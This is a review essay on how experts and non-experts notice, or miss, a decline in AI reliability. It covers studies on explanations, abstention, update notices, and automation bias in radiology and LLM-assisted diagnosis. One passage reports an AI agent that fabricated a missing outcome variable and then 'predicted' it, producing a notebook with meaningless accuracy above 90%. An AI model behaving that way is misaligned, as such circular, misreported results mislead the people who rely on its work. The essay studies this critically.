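An explanation gives users more to check, so it could expose a system that has started to reason badly. But a model can also produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and users need relevant knowledge to notice the error. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who already knew how to solve a problem could judge the AI's answer without an explanation. When they were given a summary of the AI's reasoning, their judgments were highly accurate and they seldom accepted wrong answers.

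The people who want explanations may be the ones least able to check them. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants rated explanations of the AI's verdict as more useful than no explanation only when the claim was new to them. Familiarity with a claim made no significant difference to how often they agreed with the AI. Participants had full knowledge of only 2.5% of the claims, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people with expert-level familiarity with AI reported less trust than people new to it in both deliberately misleading and honest explanations.

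Showing the evidence behind each claim an AI makes can lower users' trust in it without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that did this for answers about research papers. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the AI than when they used an ordinary interface, but relied on it about as much. Several had little time to edit the answers, and a study this small could easily miss a moderate change in reliance.

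### When the AI declines to answer

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of how people who do and don't consider themselves experts respond to the same signal. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They answered first, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. They never learned which answers were good.

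The AI always gave advice to one group, but showed the other "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and all the advice in the experiment was sound. The researchers called the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest "experts". On the last two decisions, they accepted 38% of recommendations if the AI had always advised them and 53% if it had sometimes declined. Everyone else accepted slightly fewer if the AI had sometimes declined (68%) than if it had always advised them (73%). That difference could be chance, but the difference between experts' and non-experts' responses was statistically significant.

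Declining to answer seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest rather than made them more receptive. In cases where their first answer was poor, they accepted similar shares of advice in both conditions before the AI first declined (61% and 57%); afterwards, they accepted 67% from an AI that sometimes declined and 41% from one that always advised. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires people who believe they can manage alone, and these participants did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined. But the researchers estimate that the lower effort raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points.

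The pattern disappeared when skill was measured by how well people answered before seeing any advice, rather than by their own ratings. The result therefore concerns people who feel expert, whether or not they are.

The refusals carried no information about the quality of the AI's advice, because the researchers had placed them at random. But the instructions said that the AI would advise when it judged its input to be beneficial, and a participant who believed this could reasonably have taken the remaining advice more seriously. The self-rated experts accepted more advice, but the refusals did not measurably raise their confidence in the AI's recommendations compared with other people's.

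In real use, refusals can reflect a change in the model, since models differ in how often they guess when they lack the answer. But a user who sees more refusals after an update has to check the answers the model does give to tell whether it has less knowledge or guesses less often.

### Do experts judge content and non-experts surface?

A common argument is that experts judge an answer by its content, while non-experts judge it by whether it reads well, sounds confident and looks complete. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice for people with type 2 diabetes, calls this danger a "fluency illusion". Physicians in the study saw some value in AI for educating patients but rejected it as a clinical authority. The paper argues that patients, unlike professionals, have little means of telling whether a well-worded answer is medically sound.

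The clearest evidence for this comes from 20 professionals whom Ma and colleagues watched try to predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left. When given the whole task in one request, the AI agent made up this missing record from certain variables and then "predicted" it from the same variables. The resulting notebook looked complete and reported accuracy above 90%, but that figure was meaningless. Two experts and no novices recognised this circularity in their own work. Four of seven experts could explain what information their model used, compared with one of ten novices.

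But experts could see the flaw only if they checked the agent's work, and three of the eight scored zero for understanding. Those three had left most of the work to the agent, and one passed everything to three subagents and ran out of time to review the result.

Surface features can also sway people who are familiar with AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels saying whether a human or an AI had written an argument influenced how participants judged it, even though they reported high familiarity with AI. That familiarity didn't prevent the effect, though it may have reduced it. Familiarity with AI is also different from skill in spotting bad arguments, which would be the relevant domain expertise.

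Jones and colleagues found that a full conversation persuaded 42% of students to abandon an answer they were confident about, compared with 17% for a bare statement that another answer was correct. Fluent wording could explain much of the difference, but a conversation also contains reasons, and being persuaded by reasons is not in itself a mistake. Longer conversations were no more persuasive than shorter ones. In a fourth experiment, language models persuaded people more often than human advisors did (83% against 65%). The models' messages were about four times as long, but the models also had more knowledge about the questions.

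*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) offers a more plausible version of the argument. Developers train models to produce answers that people like, so polished wording no longer depends on whether an answer is right. On this account, polish inclines all readers to trust an answer, but only some can override that inclination. This is consistent with the behavior of the experts who delegated everything and missed the flaw.

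The difference matters most when a new model writes equally well whether or not it is right. Suppose an older model is right 80% of the time, and writes well in 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Users can then judge its answers fairly well by style, because a well-written answer has a 90% chance of being right and a clumsy one only 40%. If the newer model writes well in 98% of both its right and wrong answers, style no longer helps users tell them apart.

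| Errors missed per 100 answers | Older model, 80% right | Newer model, still 80% right | Newer model, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert who accepts whatever reads well | 8 | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| Expert who checks every answer and catches 90% of errors | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Same expert, who checks only half the answers after the upgrade | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |

Non-experts get more right answers from the new model, but they also miss more errors, even if it makes half as many, because the writing no longer gives them a warning sign. If the model later gets worse, its answers will look the same to them. Experts are safe only in their own field and only while they keep checking, and better writing gives them, too, a reason to think they can stop.

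### Version names and update notices

A familiar name is poor evidence that a model has not changed. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared trustworthiness test scores across successive releases of open-source chat models and found that they moved by 8 percentage points on average between releases in the same named line. A user who assumes that a good score still applies because the name is familiar could therefore be quite wrong.

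A notice that the model has changed is more useful. Like news of an incident, it can prompt people to recheck the model before they see an error themselves. In the earlier hospital chatbot example, the user started with a one-in-20 estimate that accuracy had dropped, and six errors in 20 answers raised it to slightly more than half. If a notice had first raised the estimate to one in five, the same errors would have raised it to about 85%.

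But users can't tell from an update notice whether the system has become better or worse, and they tend to assume it has improved. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier work in which users often kept their trust after an update that lowered performance. They also cite evidence that merely telling users about an update can help restore trust after failures. That is welcome if the update fixed the problem, but users can't tell from the notice alone. Rahimzadeh and colleagues, whose study of Reddit posts showed how much opinion can swing around a release, advise makers to announce only abilities that users can access at launch and to pair releases with concrete uses, which would at least give people something to test.

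### Signals that helped people notice a change

Feedback on individual answers helped people most in telling a good system from a bad one. It also helped most people learn how much to rely on misleading confidence scores, and without it, few recognised that the scores were misleading. Domain knowledge can partly replace feedback, but only when people inspect the answer and treat any errors they find as evidence against the system. Notices of a new version probably help as well, by giving people a reason not to dismiss new errors as bad luck.

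Other signals mostly changed how much people trusted or used a system without helping them judge how good it was. High-confidence labels made advice seem more useful whether or not it was right. Telling people that an AI was underconfident lowered their trust in its accuracy, even though it implied that the AI was right more often than its stated confidence suggested. Evidence beside each claim lowered stated trust but had no clear effect on reliance. Random refusals kept self-rated experts listening to an AI, although the refusals did not improve its advice. A system could get much worse while staying just as fluent and agreeable and keeping its familiar name, so people who judged it by these signals would have no reason to revise their trust.

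## Medical experts and novices when the advice turns wrong

People who can recognise a wrong answer should find it easier to notice that an AI has got worse. Medicine is a good place to test this because researchers can give trainees and specialists the same cases. Several teams have done so and deliberately included bad advice. Nearly all measured whether doctors reject a wrong suggestion, which isn't quite the same as noticing that the system has changed.

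### Ten right suggestions, then a mixture

The best-known example is a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had chosen themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

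| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were less than 3 percentage points more accurate than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was right, but about 26 points more accurate when it was wrong. Even so, the very experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The figures imply that they rated about 71% of the 40 mammograms correctly overall, and the inexperienced about 62%. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored lower than this because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and also overruled a fifth of the right ones.

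Some of the drop may have occurred because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read. The researchers did not check this by comparing the results with those of radiologists working without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, an experiment with chest X-rays, did include that comparison. Radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when an AI wrongly reported that there were none. Wrong advice can therefore lead radiologists to miss many abnormalities they would have found alone.

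In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. So the problem may have more to do with how doctors take advice in general than with any special trust in AI.

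The mammography experiment resembles a silent decline, since the system's error rate rose to 30% without notice after 10 good suggestions. Trusting the system after those 10 was reasonable, because a system that is right 70% of the time gets 10 in a row right only about 3% of the time. The good start may also have created a lasting first impression, as a good start did in the colour-judging experiment with feedback.

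But the study doesn't directly test recalibration. The percentages combine all 12 wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether radiologists became more likely to reject wrong suggestions as the errors accumulated. The study also had no comparison group that received only correct suggestions.

### Resisting an error and revising reliance

Suppose three radiologists each see 40 suggestions. Six of the first 20 are wrong, and so are six of the last 20.

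| Imaginary radiologist | Wrong suggestions rejected, first half → second half | Right suggestions rejected, first half → second half |
|---|---|---|
| Treats each error as a one-off | 3 of 6 → 3 of 6 | 2 of 14 → 2 of 14 |
| Learns which suggestions to doubt | 1 of 6 → 5 of 6 | 2 of 14 → 2 of 14 |
| Starts to doubt everything | 1 of 6 → 5 of 6 | 2 of 14 → 9 of 14 |

All three reject half of the wrong suggestions, so a study that reported only that average could not tell them apart. The first has enough skill to catch some errors but never changes how far to rely on the system. The other two do change, and only one of them does it well. (An expert who already examines every image as carefully as possible may have nothing to change.)

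A radiologist who resists a system's errors will disagree with it more often after it declines, which should at least give them evidence for revising their trust. The mammography results allow a rough estimate of how strong this evidence would be, if we assume that radiologists would overrule a perfect system as often as they overruled the right suggestions, and that those who gave a wrong rating after a wrong suggestion had followed it. An inexperienced radiologist would then disagree with a perfect system about 8 times in 40, and with one that is right 70% of the time also about 8 times. The decline would not change how often they disagreed, because they would overrule wrong suggestions about as rarely as right ones.

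For a very experienced radiologist, disagreements would rise from about 7 in 40 to about 10. This is only a small advantage, because someone who normally disagrees 7 times will disagree 10 or more times by chance in about one set of 40 in six. Experts may do better than these counts suggest if they feel surer of the disagreements in which they are right. Still, a doctor can catch several errors and have little reason to conclude that the system has got worse.

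### False alarms and missed findings

Experts seem to resist some kinds of error better than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. They read each scan once with commercial software that marks suspected aneurysms and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The software raised a false alarm on half of the scans. Beforehand, the researchers showed the radiologists five examples in which the software had been right.

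Where the software raised false alarms, the three inexperienced radiologists chose "certainly no aneurysm" in 19 of 30 ratings without the software and 7 of 30 with it. The three very experienced radiologists chose that rating in 19 of 30 both times. Both groups chose it equally often without the software, so the difference came from how they responded to the alarms rather than how suspicious the images looked to them.

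With three people in each group, one unusually independent radiologist could account for much of this result. The inexperienced radiologists also had good reason to follow the software's advice, since they found every aneurysm with it and only 69% without it. None of the scans contained an aneurysm that the software had missed. Many of the radiologists assumed that its makers had tuned it to avoid misses, and worried little about missed aneurysms.

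Experienced readers may be less likely to catch a cancer when an AI has missed it. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with it. For the cancers that the AI missed, the median share they found fell from 71% to 39%. They did better on the AI's false alarms, correctly clearing a median of 39% of cases, up from 21%. The study had no novices for comparison and only 14 cases of each kind of AI error. The reading without AI always came first, so the results of the second reading may have differed for other reasons.

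A likely explanation for the contrast is that an expert can check a false alarm by looking at the place the AI flagged, and a glance may be enough to dismiss it. The only way to catch a miss is to read the whole image as if the AI were not there, which removes much of the point of having it. If so, expertise protects people better when a system starts raising false alarms than when it starts missing things, and an increase in misses is also harder to notice.

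In an editorial on that study, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the study's author, the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance might overlook changes after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. This warning is an expert's prediction, since the AI did not change during the study. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a set of its own cases.

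The Epic Sepsis Model's poor performance went unrecognised in real use, although its performance had not declined. Hundreds of American hospitals used the program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could work out these rates. Many may have learned to ignore the alerts, but they still would not have known how many cases the program missed.

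Expertise may also weaken if people use AI routinely. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When they worked without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced an AI that points out these growths, and in 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain the difference. But if the decline in skill is real, experts may become less able to notice when the AI is wrong.

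### Where experience helped little

Other studies found a smaller advantage for experienced doctors, or none. In one study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. When the AI's advice came first, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered ratings and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Each experience level had only two radiologists, and the gap amounts to 7 decisions out of 60.

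Across all six radiologists, the share fell from 36.1% to 17.8% in a later phase, when the AI also showed a heatmap of the areas that had influenced its rating. The researchers credit the heatmaps, but the radiologists had already worked through a phase with the AI without heatmaps, so they may also have learned to doubt it. The study's design can't separate that learning, which would be evidence of revised trust, from the effect of the heatmaps.

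*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a 2023 mammography study, found that neither experience with mammograms nor experience with AI tools significantly affected radiologists' errors.

In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) report the result that looks worst for experts. They had 22 endoscopists judge videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, with and without AI. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. Roser and colleagues suggest algorithm aversion as the explanation.

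The study has too little evidence to support that explanation. Only four of the 22 participants were experts, and the finding is based on five decisions by experts and six by non-experts.

| Change in diagnosis | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was right | 5 of 183 | 6 of 457 |
| Abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 5 of 18 | 15 of 52 |
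| Corrected a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right | 16 of 57 | 70 of 183 |

People sometimes change their minds when they see the same video again, whatever the AI suggests, and that alone could produce five such changes in 183. When the AI was wrong, both groups gave up a correct diagnosis in just under 30% of cases. Eighteen decisions are too few to rule out a large difference, so the similar rates don't show that experts and non-experts are equally easy to mislead. The experts corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the AI was right, which fits aversion somewhat better, but four people are a weak basis for any claim about experts.

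### Physicians and faulty advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

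Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning quality, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all the harm came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. As Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable, but not whether the training helped.

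According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Neither that figure nor the overall scores show whether anyone stopped consulting it after spotting an error, or trusted it less on the next case. A physician who became suspicious might have done better on the later altered cases and worse on the unaltered ones, and the two changes could cancel out in the average.

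A second trial tested a way to help physicians notice wrong advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on how three other language models rated the recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

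Unlike a general warning to be sceptical, the traffic light indicates which recommendations to doubt. It probably produced most of the effect, but the trial tested both signals together and can't confirm that. Physicians who follow the light are relying on other models to find the errors. If those models got worse too, the physicians might be no better able to notice than before.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a study of skin disease in which people without medical training trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while primary care physicians largely resisted incorrect ones. Orson Xu, one of the researchers, explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while laypeople use the explanation to form their opinion. The people who did worst without AI deferred to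 it most.

That supports the idea that domain expertise helps people catch errors. The comparison is imperfect, though, because laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed possible diagnoses for a range of skin diseases. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also reports that the physicians deferred to the AI noticeably more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. This could partly explain why the physicians in Pakistan did worse, since they could look at ChatGPT's recommendation before making up their minds.

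### Spotting the error and following it anyway

Even doctors who judge a case correctly may act on the AI's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee doctors false estimates of breast cancer risk, and scored their rating of the image separately from their plan for the patient. When the trainees rated the image correctly, they still changed the plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. They gave a wrong rating but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

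Fear of blame may be one reason. In the aneurysm study, two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up anything the software flagged, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Such a radiologist could notice a rise in false alarms, correctly trust the software less, and still order just as many extra scans.

### Following trust from one case to the next

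Two studies tracked trust over several cases, though neither changed the AI partway through. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for injuries and disease on X-rays of arms and hands. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used in the study. Each person saw three of them, with a heatmap and then the AI's answer, and never learned the correct answers.

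The students said the AI's verdict had changed their mind 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, its feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, accuracy rose by about the same amount in both groups, 13.0 points for the students and 14.7 for the radiographers. This suggests the radiographers were better at choosing when to switch, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, and 40 of the 94 participants viewed the X-rays on a phone.

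Trust fell by 0.7 points in both groups on a scale from 0 to 5, from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the radiographers. So the group that seemed better at resisting wrong advice did not lose more trust than the other. Three examinations gave both groups little evidence for judging the AI, and about a sixth of the participants did not give a final rating. The AI had been equally poor from the start, so the drop also reflects disappointed expectations.

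*Adjust for Trust* gave doctors far more evidence. In its experiments, groups of 20 doctors each worked through 30 cases with a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. After every case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. *Adjust for Trust* compared these ratings with the doctors' decisions on the next case when they disagreed with the AI. In these disagreements, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

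Doctors' reliance on the AI thus rose and fell with their trust. Lower trust protected them from the AI's errors but also made them miss good advice. They resemble the hypothetical radiologist who starts to doubt everything more than the one who learns which suggestions to doubt. Part of the pattern may come from differences between trusting and distrustful doctors rather than changes within each doctor. The AI's underlying reliability never changed, so many of the rises and falls in trust were probably reactions to runs of good or bad advice that occurred by chance.

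## Whether expertise speeds or slows revision

An expert who catches an AI's mistake still has to decide how much less to trust it. In a study by Rainey and colleagues, radiographers seemed better than students at resisting wrong advice, but both groups lost the same amount of trust. There are good reasons to expect experts to revise their trust either more or less than other people do.

### Two opposed arguments

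The argument that experts revise faster goes like this:

1. Experts can often tell unaided whether an output is right.
2. Each output they examine therefore gives them evidence about how reliable the AI is.
3. They use that evidence to revise their view of the AI as well as to settle the case.
4. So after the same number of outputs, their estimate has moved further towards the truth than a non-expert's.

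The argument that they revise more slowly has different premises:

1. Experts start with a firm view of what a machine can do in their field.
2. They are confident in their own judgment.
3. When the AI disagrees with them, they conclude that it is wrong, and when it agrees, they learn nothing they didn't already believe.
4. So their estimate stays roughly where it began, whatever the AI does.

The first two premises of the argument that expertise speeds revision are strong. Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be 90% or 70% reliable, then sees an answer that looks wrong. The chance that the lower figure is right should rise from 50% to about 70% if the user misjudges only one answer in 20, but to only 52% if the user misjudges eight in 20. The third premise is weak because people can treat each error as a one-off.

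Expertise may slow revision if experts start with firm views, but this is only a delay, since enough evidence will outweigh those views. Experts' confidence in their own judgment can have a more lasting effect. For example, a doctor who is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions might count every disagreement with an AI as the AI's mistake. If the AI improves from 80% accuracy to 100%, and its errors were unrelated to the doctor's, its accuracy will appear to the doctor to rise only from 68% to 80%. The doctor could watch a perfect AI for years without concluding that it was better than they were.

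That limit disappears if the right answer comes from another source, such as a laboratory test. Both arguments may therefore be true of some experts, with faster revision more likely when outside feedback is available. They could also apply at different stages of a career. If skill at judging outputs levels off while aversion to advice keeps growing, people with moderate experience would revise best.

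### Trained people who reacted more

*Training and AI Aversion*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is the most direct test, but only an abstract without figures is available. It compared people trained in a prediction task with a control group that had equal experience of the task. Trained people were slightly more willing to take an AI's advice. They also reacted more strongly to its performance than the control group did, both in reducing the weight they gave its advice after it did badly and in increasing it after the AI outperformed them. In follow-up studies, the penalty for doing badly was more pronounced, and the effect extended to unrelated tasks.

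This supports the argument that expertise speeds revision, but the meaning of "trained" matters. *Expertise, Personal Experience and Algorithm Aversion* (Gao, Wang and Wang, 2021) is a registered plan worded so similarly that it probably describes the same project. The plan was to give 1,200 people ten prediction tasks, with immediate feedback for the "experts" and delayed feedback for the "laypeople". Each participant would then see several possible results of a comparison between themselves and the AI, and the researchers would measure how their weight of advice changed.

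If the experiment followed this plan, its experts had practised on ten cases. They had no career experience and no long-held view of AI to defend, both of which might make a real expert slower to revise their trust.

Prompt feedback on their own scores could also make people react more to news about the AI's performance, even if it doesn't help them judge the AI's outputs. Someone who knows that they usually score 70 and hears that the AI beat them by 12 can infer that it scored about 82, while someone with little idea of their own score learns much less about the AI from the same news. This could explain part of the result if the control group had not yet received its feedback.

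The effect on unrelated tasks also suggests that skill is only part of the explanation. In another plan, Gao and colleagues proposed training people to predict either exam scores from application profiles or celebrities' body mass index from photographs, then measuring how much they followed advice on the other task. If the published effect comes from this design, it can't depend on people's ability to judge the AI's answers in the second task. Quick feedback may simply teach people to pay attention to results.

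A bigger reaction is also not necessarily better. An AI that beats a person four times in five will still lose one comparison in five, so a single loss is weak evidence against it. Without figures, we cannot tell whether the trained group or the control group came closer to revising their trust by the right amount.

Practising doctors would make a better test of expertise. In 2022, Gao, Wang and Wang registered a plan, *Expertise, Personal Experience, and Algorithm Aversion (study 4)*, to tell some of about 262 doctors how their performance compared with a diagnostic AI's, and then measure how often each doctor switched to the AI's advice. The registry lists no results.

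### Experts who discount AI from the start

Professionals often give an algorithm little weight to begin with. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

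Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) measured this discount against an exact standard in a much larger study of professionals, *AI adoption by human experts*. They surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. The physicians read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. They estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive results from either a familiar urine test called a dipstick or a hypothetical AI tool. They told both groups that the method detected 80% of infections and correctly gave a negative result for 60% of patients without one.

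The same result should therefore have changed both groups' estimates equally. An estimate of 50% should have risen to 67% after a positive result and fallen to 25% after a negative one. On average, physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result.

That average combines a large minority of physicians who hardly used the AI with a majority who used it almost as much as physicians used the dipstick, a test they knew well. In the AI group, 34% moved by less than 3 points in most of their cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. If those "non-adopters" moved by about 2 points on average, the other physicians in the AI group moved by about 15, not far below the dipstick average.

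Huang and colleagues linked the answers to national records and found no meaningful relation between adoption and prescribing habits or quality of care, so the non-adopters don't seem to have been better doctors who needed less help. Adopters did tend to work in clinics that used more email and video consultations.

The AI's result may have contained less new information than the dipstick's, because the tool drew on the patient's clinical history and the physicians had already seen some of that history when they made their first estimate. It would then be sensible for them to revise their estimates less. But a later part of the survey makes this explanation less likely. Physicians saw a dipstick result and an AI result together, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. These physicians revised their estimates almost as much as those who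 were told that the two results were independent. Since physicians made so little allowance for an overlap they were told about, they probably did not make a large allowance for one they had to infer.

The Danish result fits the first premise of the argument that expertise slows revision, but it doesn't show that experts learn slowly. The physicians were revising their view of a patient, and they never found out whether the AI had been right. Someone who starts with a low opinion of an AI and learns at a normal speed would therefore answer this survey the same way as someone who never learns. The survey also had no lay participants. It compared a new tool with an old one, so part of the discount may come from unfamiliarity and have little to do with AI or expertise.

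Physicians did respond to stated accuracy. In the later cases, those told that the AI and the dipstick were more accurate revised their judgments more after positive results than those told of less accurate ones. The groups had also used different methods earlier, but the result suggests that at least some experts would respond if a maker announced a better version.

### Advice accepted in one direction

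An expert's view of an AI is often more detailed than a single estimate of its reliability. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, Basu, Dennis and colleagues used two randomized experiments, a field study and interviews to study experts who assessed investments with advice from an AI. Advice against investing changed the experts' evaluations, but advice to invest had no significant effect. This pattern did not appear when the advice came from a human, so a general fear of losses can't explain it.

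The experts reasoned that a good investment must satisfy two kinds of criteria. Some rest on explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and others on tacit knowledge, the feel for a case that comes from experience. The experts thought that AI could apply only the explicit kind. Because failing either kind is enough to rule an investment out, they believed that the AI could have good grounds for rejecting an investment but not for approving one.

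This reasoning justifies treating an AI's yes with caution, but not ignoring it. Suppose a good proposal must meet both explicit and tacit criteria, half of all proposals meet each set, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that the AI applies the explicit criteria perfectly but knows nothing about the tacit ones. Before the AI gives its advice, a proposal has a 25% chance of being good. A no lowers that to zero, and a yes raises it to 50%. Only an expert who had already checked the explicit criteria thoroughly would learn nothing from the yes.

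The experts used the AI's positive advice as a prompt to examine the tacit side of the case, and they often reached a different view from the AI's.

The same habit could keep experts from noticing an improvement. If the AI learned to judge the tacit criteria too, its yes would become much stronger evidence. But experts who test every yes against their own tacit judgment, and blame the AI for each disagreement, would not see the change until the investments succeeded or failed, which might take years.

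The Danish physicians also responded unevenly, but in the other direction. They revised their beliefs by about the right amount after a positive AI result but too little after a negative one, even though the negative result was more informative. They correctly distinguished between positive and negative dipstick results, so they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

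A general dislike of AI can't explain both patterns. The investment experts applied a theory about what AI could do. The physicians seem to have learned from experience how to read one particular test, and that skill did not carry over to an equally accurate new tool. So an expert may revise their trust well with a tool they have used for years and badly with its replacement.

### People who are experts in half of the task

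Comparisons between experts and novices always risk reflecting other differences between the groups, such as age or confidence. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) avoided this by making every participant an expert in one half of a task and a novice in the other. All 300 participants worked with a simulated AI, half of them classifying shapes and half animals. Some items were familiar, such as circles and cats. Others were shapes invented for the study or obscure animals such as the markhor, a wild goat.

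The AI was 80% accurate for ten items, 20% for the next ten, and 80% again for the last ten. Participants got no feedback. They correctly judged whether the AI was right on 99.7% of the familiar shapes and 90% of the familiar animals, but did no better than chance on the unfamiliar ones.

Participants used the AI's performance on the familiar half of the items to judge its answers on the unfamiliar half. When the AI had just identified a familiar shape correctly, the odds that a participant would agree with it about the next unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high as after an error. A participant who agreed half the time after an error would therefore agree about 62% of the time after a correct answer. The result with animals was similar.

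This is good evidence for the first three premises of the argument that expertise speeds revision. Skilled people could get feedback on the AI from their own knowledge, and they applied that feedback to the AI more widely. It also shows how an expert could detect a decline in areas they know nothing about.

It is doubtful that participants revised their trust enough. When the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 fell from 3.9 to 3.2 in the shape task and from 4.4 to 3.7 in the animal task. There is no single correct size for the drop, but participants recognised almost every error on the familiar shapes, so a failure to notice errors can't explain why the drop was small.

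A message from the AI could change trust as much as that collapse did. Before the last ten items, some participants read a message that the AI's model had been updated. By the end, their trust was about 0.7 points higher than that of participants who read no message. It was also higher than at the start, although the AI was no better than it had been then. Without a message, trust recovered only partly.

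Using the AI's performance on familiar items to judge it on unfamiliar ones worked in this experiment because the researchers made the AI get worse at both. Pareek and colleagues point out that this inference can mislead when the AI's abilities differ between the two. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether expertise slows revision, because being able to tell a circle from a triangle doesn't give people a professional reputation or a theory of what AI can't do.

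### Flawed answers that left trust unmoved

A small exploratory study is less encouraging about people with some professional background. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that continuously estimates how much its user trusts it. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. Eight had a relevant background and at least two years' experience, and seven were doctoral students from other fields. A hidden researcher introduced flaws into some answers, targeting qualities the participants had said were important to them.

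In 16 of 25 such declines, involving both experts and non-experts, the estimate of the user's trust did not change. For experts in the hiring task, it stayed the same five times and fell twice. For non-experts in the financial task, it rose slightly on average. In the legal task, one non-expert's trust rose after the first flaw, then fell from 0.88 to 0.65 after the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

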